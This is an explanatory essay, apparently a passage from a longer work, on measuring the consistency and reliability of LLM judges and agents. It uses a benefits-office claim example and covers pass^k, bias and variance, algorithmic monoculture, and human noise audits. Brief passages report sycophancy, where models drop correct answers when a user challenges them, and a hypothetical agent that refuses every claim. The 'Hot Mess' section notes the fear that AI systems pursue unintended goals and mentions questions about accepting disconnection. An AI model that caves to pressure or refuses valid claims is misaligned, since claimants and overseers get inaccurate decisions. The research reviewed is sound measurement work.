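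Rewriting the rules without changing their meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes caused by repetition alone. In three of the four models, the most disruptive rewrite moved exceptions from their rules into a separate section at the front. The benefits office's difficulty comes entirely from an exception, so the exception's position in the prompt seems worth testing.

Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. This changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. They conclude that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to real changes in the rules, but that seems overstated given these figures. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess verdict flips under rewrites that kept the meaning.

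Under equivalent rewrites, between 18 and 43% of the four smaller judges' flips were on clear cases. The share would probably be higher in everyday use, because half the records in this part of the test were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the collection they came from.

A judge can also fail by not reacting to a relevant change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to write pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a written criterion and one meant to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged each response separately. Across 493 pairs, its verdict changed in the right direction 37.7% of the time and in the wrong direction 17.8% of the time, and it gave both responses the same verdict 39.6% of the time. Tossing a coin for each response would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so this judge did only somewhat better than chance. A paraphrase test alone could have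 missed this, because a judge that barely responds to the content may still give steady verdicts.

Some changes in a decision are improvements. Suppose the woman replies to a refusal with "Are you sure?" and the agent accepts her claim. It may have noticed an error in its count of the days, or it may have given in. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that a single flip rate doesn't distinguish between the two. They replayed about 760,000 exchanges with 11 frontier models, comparing each exchange that included a user's challenge with the same exchange without it. Challenges that asserted the opposite verdict ranked the models almost independently of challenges that only questioned the answer. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the question again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without any written reasoning.

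### Whether models read legal texts the same way twice

Legal questions are a closer match to "good cause". In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked models the same 500 questions, drawn from real cases. Each question gave the facts and both parties' arguments, and asked which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes named different winners when asked exactly the same question again, even at temperature 0. These were hard cases with arguments on both sides, so the result doesn't show how often a model's answer would change on a simple claim.

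*Prompting from the bench* (2025) systematically reworded questions about 138 insurance scenarios while keeping their literal content as constant as possible. An earlier study by Choi had Claude 3.5 paraphrase five contract scenarios, including the disputed term, and some paraphrases changed the wording substantially. In both studies, the models' answers were unstable under rewording. The 2025 study is better evidence of a fault in the model, because a changed answer is less likely to reflect a changed question. Choi's looser paraphrases may be closer to how different lawyers would describe the same dispute.

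In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein re-examined published experiments in which models interpreted legal texts. They found that small changes to the model, its settings or its input could change the answer, often in ways that would have altered the outcome of a case. They call this a reliability gap and distinguish it from an epistemic gap, the lack of any good reason to think that a model's answer measures what a legal text means. A survey that asked people who buy breakfast cereal about the temperature of the sun could give precise, repeatable results without measuring that temperature. Similarly, if the agent refused the hospital claim under every wording, the office would have closed only the reliability gap.

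### When every run has to succeed

The office may also want its agent to do longer jobs, such as looking up a hospital record, writing to the claimant and recording a decision. People can often check whether such a job succeeded. The usual measure of repeated success is *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k"), which comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in simulated customer service. *Pass^k* is the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, but not a claimant, who gets only one attempt.

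If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, all k runs succeed with probability p^k. The average of p^k over tasks therefore depends on how the successes are distributed across tasks. Both agents in the next table succeed in 90% of runs.

| k | Every task succeeds 90% of the time | Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
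| 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The second agent's figure for k = 8 is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2 = 0.58. Raising the overall success rate to the eighth power would wrongly give 0.43 for both agents, so the calculation has to apply the power to each task's success rate before averaging.

In practice p is unknown. If c of n runs on a task succeeded, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

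C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or about 0.62. Squaring the observed rate gives 0.64, which is slightly too high because it can count the same successful run twice.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this second method overestimates pass^k on average unless success is certain or impossible. The error grows with k. If the true success rate is 0.8, pass^8 is 0.17, but raising the rate observed in ten runs to the eighth power gives 0.29 on average. The standard estimate averages 0.17 but is very unstable, at 0.02 after eight successes in ten runs, 0.20 after nine and 1 after ten. An office measuring pass^8 therefore needs many more than ten runs per task, or many tasks to average over.

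*Bank-World* (2026) gives results for 25 banking tasks with eight runs each. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once (a pass@8 of 76%), while an Opus model completed 17 (68%). But Opus completed six tasks in all eight runs (a pass^8 of 24%), and Gemini completed no task in all eight (0%).

Predicting future runs this way assumes that the runs are independent and the agent's setup stays fixed. If a hospital database goes down for an afternoon, many runs will fail together. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, counted such system errors as failures. This makes sense for an office, since a claimant doesn't care which component failed, but the result therefore measures the whole system, not just the model.

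An agent's average success rate can also rise while its performance on some tasks gets worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 104 banking-support tasks from the same benchmark. Its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but its observed rate fell on 28 tasks. Chance probably explains some of those declines, but the office should still rerun its test claims by type after every update.

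Pass^k requires a definition of success, which the hospital claim lacks. The office could instead calculate the chance that k runs all reach the same decision. If each run has a 0.3 chance of accepting the claim, eight women with identical files would all get the same decision with probability 0.7⁸ + 0.3⁸, or about 6%.

### Same steps, different details

Runs can reach the same outcome in different ways. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, also by Yagubyan, measured how closely the steps in each run matched. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools for email, calendars and similar jobs. The tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so any differences came from the models.

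The first measure compares the order in which the agent uses its tools. Suppose that in one run the agent opens the woman's file, checks the hospital database and records a decision, and in another it also writes to her before checking the database. Turning the shorter sequence into the longer one takes one insertion, and the longer sequence has four steps, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The second measure compares the arguments, the details the agent passes to a tool. If the agent searches the database under the same name and start date in both runs but uses different end dates, the runs share two of four distinct details, and the score is 0.5.

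Averaged over all tasks and models, agreement was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Argument agreement was 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 on the others. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so comparing their wording would be a poor test of an agent's consistency.

Only the similarity of tool sequences predicted success. Agents completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time when this similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Its correlation with success was modest, at 0.32. The correlation for argument similarity was 0.12, which could be due to chance. Different arguments, such as search terms or date formats, often lead to the same result.

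Part of the first correlation comes from the scoring. A run counted as correct only if it used every required tool, so a run that skipped one was both wrong and less similar to the others. The office also shouldn't conclude that differences in arguments are harmless. If its agent records each decision through a tool, two runs that reach opposite decisions may differ only in a single argument, "accept" or "refuse".

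Yagubyan suggests comparing the first two tool calls of each new run with those of a reference run, because most first divergences occurred there. Selecting cases for review this way would take little effort, but it would miss later divergences and flag some runs that merely took a different reasonable route.

### A broader measure of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these tests in a framework of 12 measures, based on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The measures fall into four groups. *Consistency* covers whether repeated runs match in their outcomes, steps and costs. *Robustness* covers whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the task. *Predictability* covers whether an agent's stated confidence indicates when it will succeed, and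 *safety* covers how often the agent breaks constraints and how much harm results.

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail and 0 if they split evenly. If accepting the hospital claim counted as success, that task would score (2 × 0.3 − 1)² = 0.16. A small number of runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, as in this study, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average rather than 0.

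The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 research and file-handling tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Over that period, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA.

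Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. They handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when only the wording of the task changed.

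Recent models' stated confidence was better *calibrated*, meaning that tasks they rated at 80% confidence, for example, succeeded closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA they weren't noticeably better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they completed than to the ones they failed. An agent that succeeds on 80% of claims and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help an officer decide which claims to check.

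Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because averaging could hide a rare but disastrous failure. They also argue that an agent working without human review needs higher reliability than one whose output a person approves first. Their findings come from two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, so a different setup might give different results.

The prompt measure divides accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, so here too, changes in opposite directions cancel out.

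### An agent that always refuses

An agent that refuses every claim would do very well on most of these tests. If the office assembles 100 claims whose outcomes its officers agree on, and 80 of them deserve refusal, the agent would decide those 80 correctly.

| Measure | Result for an agent that always refuses |
|---|---|
| Flip rate under repetition, paraphrase or irrelevant changes | 0 |
| Decisions that move the wrong way after a relevant change | 0 |
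| Outcome consistency | 1 |
| Prompt robustness | 1 |
| pass^8 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa between two wordings | Undefined (0/0) |

The refusing agent's pass^8 is well above the 0.43 of an agent with a 90% chance of handling each claim correctly. The better agent's errors fall on different claims in different runs, while the refusing agent fails the same 20 people every time.

The one-way test doesn't catch this agent because its decision never changes, so it never changes in the wrong direction. The office also needs tests in which the decision should change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tools for testing judging models, includes some that reverse the meaning of a text. Weng and colleagues switch from a strict policy to a lenient one to detect judges that ignore the policy and would therefore pass the rewording test automatically.

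An obvious test of this kind for the benefits office is to change the delay from 41 days to 12, which should turn any refusal based on lateness into an acceptance. That would expose an agent that always refuses, but not one that applies the 30-day limit and ignores the exception. To catch the second agent, the office needs a late claim that nobody would refuse, such as one from a woman who was unconscious for all 41 days and has the records to prove it. So the office still needs at least a few cases with clear right answers on each side of the rule.

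Even an agent that passes these tests may be consistently too strict. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goals. For example, an agent might always require four weeks in hospital where the office's own officers would accept two. It would still give the same decision under every wording and respond correctly to both the 12-day claim and the unconscious claimant.

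## Systematic and scattered errors

The agent that always requires four weeks in hospital instead of two makes a systematic error, because it misses in the same direction every time. An agent that requires one week in one run, two in the next and three in another makes scattered errors, even though its average is right. The formula used in the earlier comparison of rules and agents includes both kinds of error, since expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. The first agent has a bias of 2 weeks and no variance, so its expected squared error is 4. The second has no bias and a variance of 2/3, so its expected squared error is 2/3.

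Averaging several runs reduces only the variance, so the office has to deal with bias by changing the instruction or the model, or by correcting the results. If an officer notices a wrong refusal, a sensible first step is to run the claim another ten times. If the agent accepts it in eight of them, rewriting the instruction may fix little and could disrupt decisions on other claims. If the agent refuses it all ten times, averaging more runs won't correct the error.

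### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of error dominates when language models fail. Their interest came from AI safety, where a common fear is that a capable system will consistently pursue a goal nobody intended. Such failures would appear as bias, while a system that fails differently each time would show mostly variance. They defined *error-incoherence* as the variance divided by the total error, each summed over a set of questions. It is 0 if every error is systematic and 1 if every error is scattered.

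The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), programming problems (SWE-bench) and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept disconnection. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance partly reflects changes in the prompt as well as chance.

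Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every task. Difficulty could explain part of this, since models reason for longer on harder questions and get more of them wrong. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the runs on each question at their median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variance made up a much larger share of their errors. This comparison controls for differences between questions, though a run may also grow long because the model was already uncertain. When they raised the reasoning budget through the providers' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

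The effect of model size was mixed. On easy MMLU questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made less error overall, but on hard questions their bias shrank faster than their variance. The same happened in small models that the researchers trained to imitate a step-by-step optimisation procedure. The researchers also cite a survey in which one group ranked animals, institutions, AI models and famous humans by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, but the rankings came from 11 people and are evidence about impressions more than behaviour.

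To test combining answers, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. Voting on yes-or-no decisions works differently and can make an error more systematic. Hägele and colleagues note that combining answers is often impractical for agents that act, because many actions are irreversible. The benefits office could average ten draft scores for the hospital claim, but not ten letters its agent has already sent.

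### What the share of variance can hide

The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this definition has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, even though it hardly ever errs. It also argues that the results on model size lean the other way. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. A reply from the researchers' side agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues explain that total error falls as models grow, and that their measure describes what the errors look like, not how often they occur.

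The objection about the size of the error seems right, and it is especially strong for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the right decision is to accept, and the agent does so with probability p. Its squared error is

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

and the variance share is p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p. For a single claim, then, the share equals the chance of getting it right. If a new version of the agent raises that chance from 30% to 90%, its error falls from 0.70 to 0.10 while its error-incoherence triples. Over a set of claims the share can move either way, so the office should look at the bias and the variance themselves before it looks at their ratio.

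Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias exists only relative to a target, which is why they chose tasks with correct answers, unit tests or some other defined goal. For open-ended answers to the safety questions, they measured only how much the answers varied. The hospital claim has no agreed target. If the agent accepts it 30% of the time, its errors look quite different depending on what the office treats as right:

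| Target | Bias² | Variance | Squared error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Refuse | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.5, because half the officers would accept | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 84% |

The agent behaves the same way in all three rows. Only the variance is independent of the target, so the office can report the variance without settling the dispute. The office can also report a bias if it names the target, for instance "20 percentage points below our officers' acceptance rate".

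### A hundred officers or one model

Suppose the office has 100 officers who each decide how many days of lateness a claimant's circumstances excuse, and each claim has a right answer. Some officers are strict and others generous, and their biases average zero with a standard deviation of 6 days. Each officer's decisions also vary between occasions, with a standard deviation of 4 days. A claim sent to a random officer has an expected squared error of 36 + 16 = 52. The office could replace them all with one model that is 5 days too strict and whose decisions vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 days. The model's expected squared error is 25 + 4 = 29, so it makes smaller errors on average.

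If the officers share 1,000 claims equally, their errors mostly cancel, and their average allowance will typically be within about 0.6 days of the right average. But the model errs in the same direction on every claim, so its average will be 5 days too low however many claims it decides.

The next table shows what this means for people who filed 41 days late, assuming that all the errors follow normal distributions.

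| Days that the circumstances excuse | Right decision | Wrong decisions by officers | Wrong decisions by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Accept | 8% | 1% |
| 44 | Accept | 34% | 84% |
| 38 | Refuse | 34% | 0% |
| 31 | Refuse | 8% | 0% |

The model is better in three of the four rows, but nearly all its mistakes affect people who narrowly deserved to succeed. A second chance also helps these people less with the model than with officers. Someone with 44 excusable days who could take a refusal to another randomly chosen officer would be refused both times with probability 0.34², or about 11%, while two runs of the model would both refuse her 71% of the time.

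The example favors the officers by assuming that their biases average zero. Officers who learned the job from the same manual may all be biased in the same direction. If they were 4 days too strict on average, their squared error would rise to 68 and their average bias would be almost as large as the model's. The office could also correct the model's constant bias by adding 5 days to every allowance, which would cut the squared error to 4. The case against the model therefore depends largely on a bias that nobody has measured, or that a single correction would not remove because it differs between kinds of claimant.

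### When many deciders share one algorithm

The same problem can spread across organisations. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the top remaining candidate in either its own private ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms.

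An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, by a factor of 0.5 for the private rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
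|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but once both have switched, they get 6.18 each instead of 6.21. If the shared ranking wrongly puts the worst candidate second, the firm that hires second gets that candidate, whereas an independent ranking would have reassessed the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always a more accurate algorithm that produces this result.

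The loss in the example is only about half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but doesn't settle the question for other markets. The loss also depends on firms competing for the same people, so it wouldn't arise among benefits offices, which don't compete for claimants.

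*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies whether shared algorithms harm individuals by causing the same people to be rejected everywhere, which researchers call *systemic exclusion*. Suppose four benefit programmes each wrongly refuse 10% of eligible people. If their errors are independent, one eligible person in 10,000 is refused all four benefits. If all four use the same model and it makes the same mistakes, one in ten is. Each programme's error rate is 10% in both cases, so auditing the programmes one at a time would not reveal the difference.

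### How similar different models' mistakes are

Buying from different companies should help if their models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using existing test results. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company or with the same underlying design, but also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

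Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. With 20 firms choosing at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been clearly unsuitable, so the gap may not all be unfair exclusion. In a version where each firm could fill only one job, applicants who found work did best when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants got several offers and could choose among them. A benefits claimant gains no comparable advantage from being accepted by several offices.

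When models make similar mistakes, having one check another is also less effective. In the same study, models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked an answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. If the office's agent and its reviewer both misread hospital letters, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistaken refusals.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines a weakness in these measurements. Suppose two models each answer the easy half of a set of questions correctly with probability 0.95 and the hard half with probability 0.45, independently of each other. Both have an accuracy of 70%, so a simple calculation predicts that they will be right or wrong together 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. They actually match about 70% of the time, because both find the same questions hard. When Jo and colleagues allowed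 for difficulty in the two collections above, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the researchers estimated a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If the models are nearly identical, errors caused by a shared quirk can't be told apart from errors caused by a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared once they added other companies' models. They conclude that the smaller set can't show whether its models are independent. In the larger set, the models clustered more by developer and family than by subject strengths, which suggests some monoculture.

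When every model refuses a woman's claim, the claim may be hard or the models may share a habit. Although the reason makes no difference to her, it matters to an office deciding what to do about the refusals. Adding a model from an unrelated developer may correct a shared habit but probably won't make a hard claim easier.

Adding copies of the same model helps much less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between errors from separate runs of the same model. With correlation ρ, n forecasters are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies are equivalent to 10 / 7.1, or about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Here too, some of the correlation presumably reflects question difficulty.

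### Choosing a model as choosing a policy

Models can also differ systematically on questions with no agreed right answer. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner and Krzus, 2025) studied advice on whether to break a contract. A supplier that has promised goods to one buyer might get a much better offer from another. If it could break the first contract, compensate the first buyer in full and still come out ahead, lawyers would call this an efficient breach. Judges such as Oliver Wendell Holmes and Richard Posner treated a contract as a choice between performing and paying. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberately breaking a promise wrongs the other party in a way that money alone can't repair.

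The study collected 158,388 decisions from five models. Rizner reports in his summary that, on the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. Every model correctly calculated the price at which breach becomes profitable, about $2,001, so they didn't disagree about the arithmetic. When the contract already fixed the damages for a breach, the models recommended breach 8.9 percentage points more often on average. Telling them to act as the client's attorney raised the breach recommendation rate by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and left it at 100% for GPT-5.

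This is a working paper from Filevine, a legal technology company where Rizner works. The models' developers have since released newer ones, so the exact percentages probably don't describe current products. But a gap of 96 points on identical facts is far too large to be chance variation between runs, and an office that tested only GPT-5 would have measured zero variance and seen no sign of a dispute. Deciding which model is biased requires first taking a side between Holmes and Shiffrin, and a client who picks one of these models is effectively taking a side too, perhaps without knowing it.

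Rizner recommends that practitioners disclose their models and prompts, compare several systems when the stakes are high, and consider naming a "model of record" in the contract. Naming the model would also help the benefits office's claimants, who could learn in advance how it tends to decide. But it would turn whatever tendencies the developer's training happened to produce into the office's policy on good cause. Before buying a model, the office could run each candidate on claims its own officers disagree about and compare the acceptance rates. Whoever has the authority to define "good cause" should then choose the model, rather than whoever buys the software.

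## Comparing models with human decision-makers

The office's own officers might be no more consistent on the hospital claim than an agent whose decision changes from one run to the next. Organisations rarely know how much their staff disagree. In passages from the book *Noise* (2021) quoted on the economics website Econlib, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report asking 828 executives how much variation they expected in similar expert judgments. The median answer was 10%, but the book reports much larger differences among insurance underwriters.

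### Auditing human judgment

They call their method a *noise audit*. Several professionals judge the same cases independently, and the organisation checks how much their judgments differ. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes an early example from an agency much like the benefits office, the US agency that fines trucking companies for safety violations. The agency noticed that fines for identical violations could vary by region and investigator. In 2005 it brought together investigators from across the country and had them set fines independently for the same cases.

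An audit of variance in decisions doesn't require knowing the correct decisions. Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, gives the example of a bathroom scale that shows different readings when someone steps on it several times in a row. The variation is noticeable even if nobody knows the person's true weight.

The book has three main equations:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

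system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Each kind of noise is measured as a standard deviation, so its square is a variance component. *Level noise* comes from differences in average severity, such as one officer being stricter than another on all claims. *Stable pattern noise* comes from deciders' lasting reactions to particular kinds of case, and corresponds to the interaction between case and decider. *Occasion noise* is variation in one decider's judgments over time, like the variation between a model's runs.

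The first equation is the split into bias and variance used earlier, and it requires a true value. *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) reports the book's position that the equation therefore doesn't apply to evaluative judgments. The other two equations need only the judgments.

### What 208 judges did with 16 cases

One of the book's examples is a study of American federal judges from 1981. In late 1979, interviewers visited 264 judges and showed each of them 16 hypothetical cases. Every case was a bank robbery or a fraud, described by seven facts such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The judges said what sentence the offender should actually serve. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, analysed the answers of 208 judges and divided the variance as follows, in per cent:

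| Decision | Case | Judge | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37 | 10 | 53 |
| Length of prison term | 45 | 21 | 34 |
| Length of supervision | 1 | 55 | 44 |
| Size of fine | 4 | 38 | 58 |

The average prison term was seven years. For prison terms, the published mean squares are 3,316 for cases, 116 for judges and 12 for the remainder, in squared years. The same subtraction as in the earlier example with three claims turns them into noise:

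level noise² = (116 − 12) / 16 = 6.5, so level noise is 2.5 years

pattern noise² = 12, so pattern noise is 3.5 years

system noise² = 6.5 + 12 = 18.5, so system noise is 4.3 years

An interview with Kahneman published by the bank UBS gives the average difference between the sentences of two randomly chosen judges as four years. If the sentences followed a normal distribution, noise with a standard deviation of 4.3 years would make that difference nearly five years. A few very long sentences may explain the gap, because they raise the standard deviation more than the average difference.

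Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the figure for pattern noise includes occasion noise. The results still give some indication of how much of the pattern noise was stable. With 16 cases, a judge's unexplained deviations divide into 15 independent comparisons, and each case characteristic uses one. If those deviations were pure chance, each characteristic would account for about 34 / 15 = 2.3% of the total variance. The judges' differing reactions to the type of crime accounted for 11.7%, and their reactions to the offender's record for 4.8%. The four other characteristics that Clancy and colleagues list accounted for between 1.0% and 2.3% each. The judges therefore seem to have held different views about how bank robbery compares with fraud and applied them consistently for at least the length of an interview, but much of the remaining pattern noise could be chance.

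Clancy and colleagues warn that their figures are only indicators of disagreement, because the cases were hypothetical and contained less information than a real file. They also used extreme values, such as zero or 12 arrests, which may have magnified differences between judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith measured disparity in real sentences by comparing judges with similar caseloads. In 1986–87, the expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences was about 17%, or 4.9 months. The level noise in the 1981 study implies a difference of about 40%. Comparing averages can't test the figure for pattern noise, because a judge who is harsh on robbers and lenient on fraudsters may have an ordinary average.

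### When disagreement isn't a mistake

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that this definition avoids the question of which variability is unwanted. If some judges are more lenient than average, it isn't obvious why they should count as the noisy ones. In the equations, harsh judges add to level noise in the same way as lenient ones. But an organisation that wants to reduce the noise has to choose a level for everyone to move towards, and the equations don't determine that level.

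Doherty and colleagues make a similar objection to stable pattern noise. Researchers in their field call the consistent part of a person's judgments a *judgment policy*, which reflects that person's goals, values, training and experience. They think that differences in policy are often honest differences of opinion that deserve examination. The 1981 data partly support this view. Interviewers asked each judge to name the main goal of the sentence in four of the cases, and in 12 of the 16 cases no goal had majority support. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than those who wanted to rehabilitate him. A statute could settle which goal comes first, but the judges had not made a mistake by choosing either one.

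Inconsistency can also look like a difference of opinion. Doherty and colleagues use an approximate formula for the correlation between two people's judgments:

agreement ≈ G × R₁ × R₂

R₁ and R₂ measure how closely each person's judgments follow a formula based on the facts of the case, and G is the correlation between the two formulas' results. In a study of 16 managers judging job applicants for an insurance company, R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If two managers had identical policies (G = 1) and each had an R of 0.70, their judgments would have a correlation of only 0.49, and each might conclude that the other had different priorities. However, a low R doesn't prove that someone is erratic, because the formula may omit something the person consistently considers. Having the person judge some of the cases twice tests consistency more directly.

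In medicine, disagreement is more often clearly an error, because a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't. *The logic of medical reasoning* cites a finding that differences in skill can explain 44% of the variation in diagnostic decisions about pneumonia, and argues that AI tools could reduce such noise. Other medical disagreements are less clear-cut. *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives an example of level noise in which some radiation oncologists consistently mark larger volumes for treatment than others. A larger volume may catch more of the tumour but damage more healthy tissue, so the right size depends partly on how one weighs those harms. Medical researchers have long studied such variation without calling it noise, a point Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) make in the title of their review, *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*.

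*Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, endorses Sood's more general criticism that the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of an often weak literature. This is a reason to be careful with the recommendations, but it hardly affects the book's equations, which are ordinary analysis of variance.

### Models that follow the law more closely than judges

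Several experiments have given models and people the same legal cases. The best known repeats a 2016 study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. In that study, 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

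*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave the same task to GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy didn't, as with the law students in the earlier experiment. The professional judges had responded to sympathy but not to precedent. With only 31 judges, though, that experiment could only detect large effects. If about half the judges see each version of the precedent and about half of each group upholds the decision, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 18 percentage points, so the experiment couldn't reliably detect a 20-point effect of precedent.

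Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in other prompts told it to consider sympathy. Even when the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and the two researchers edited concludes that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because failed prompts can't show whether the formalism comes from the architecture, the training data or later training.

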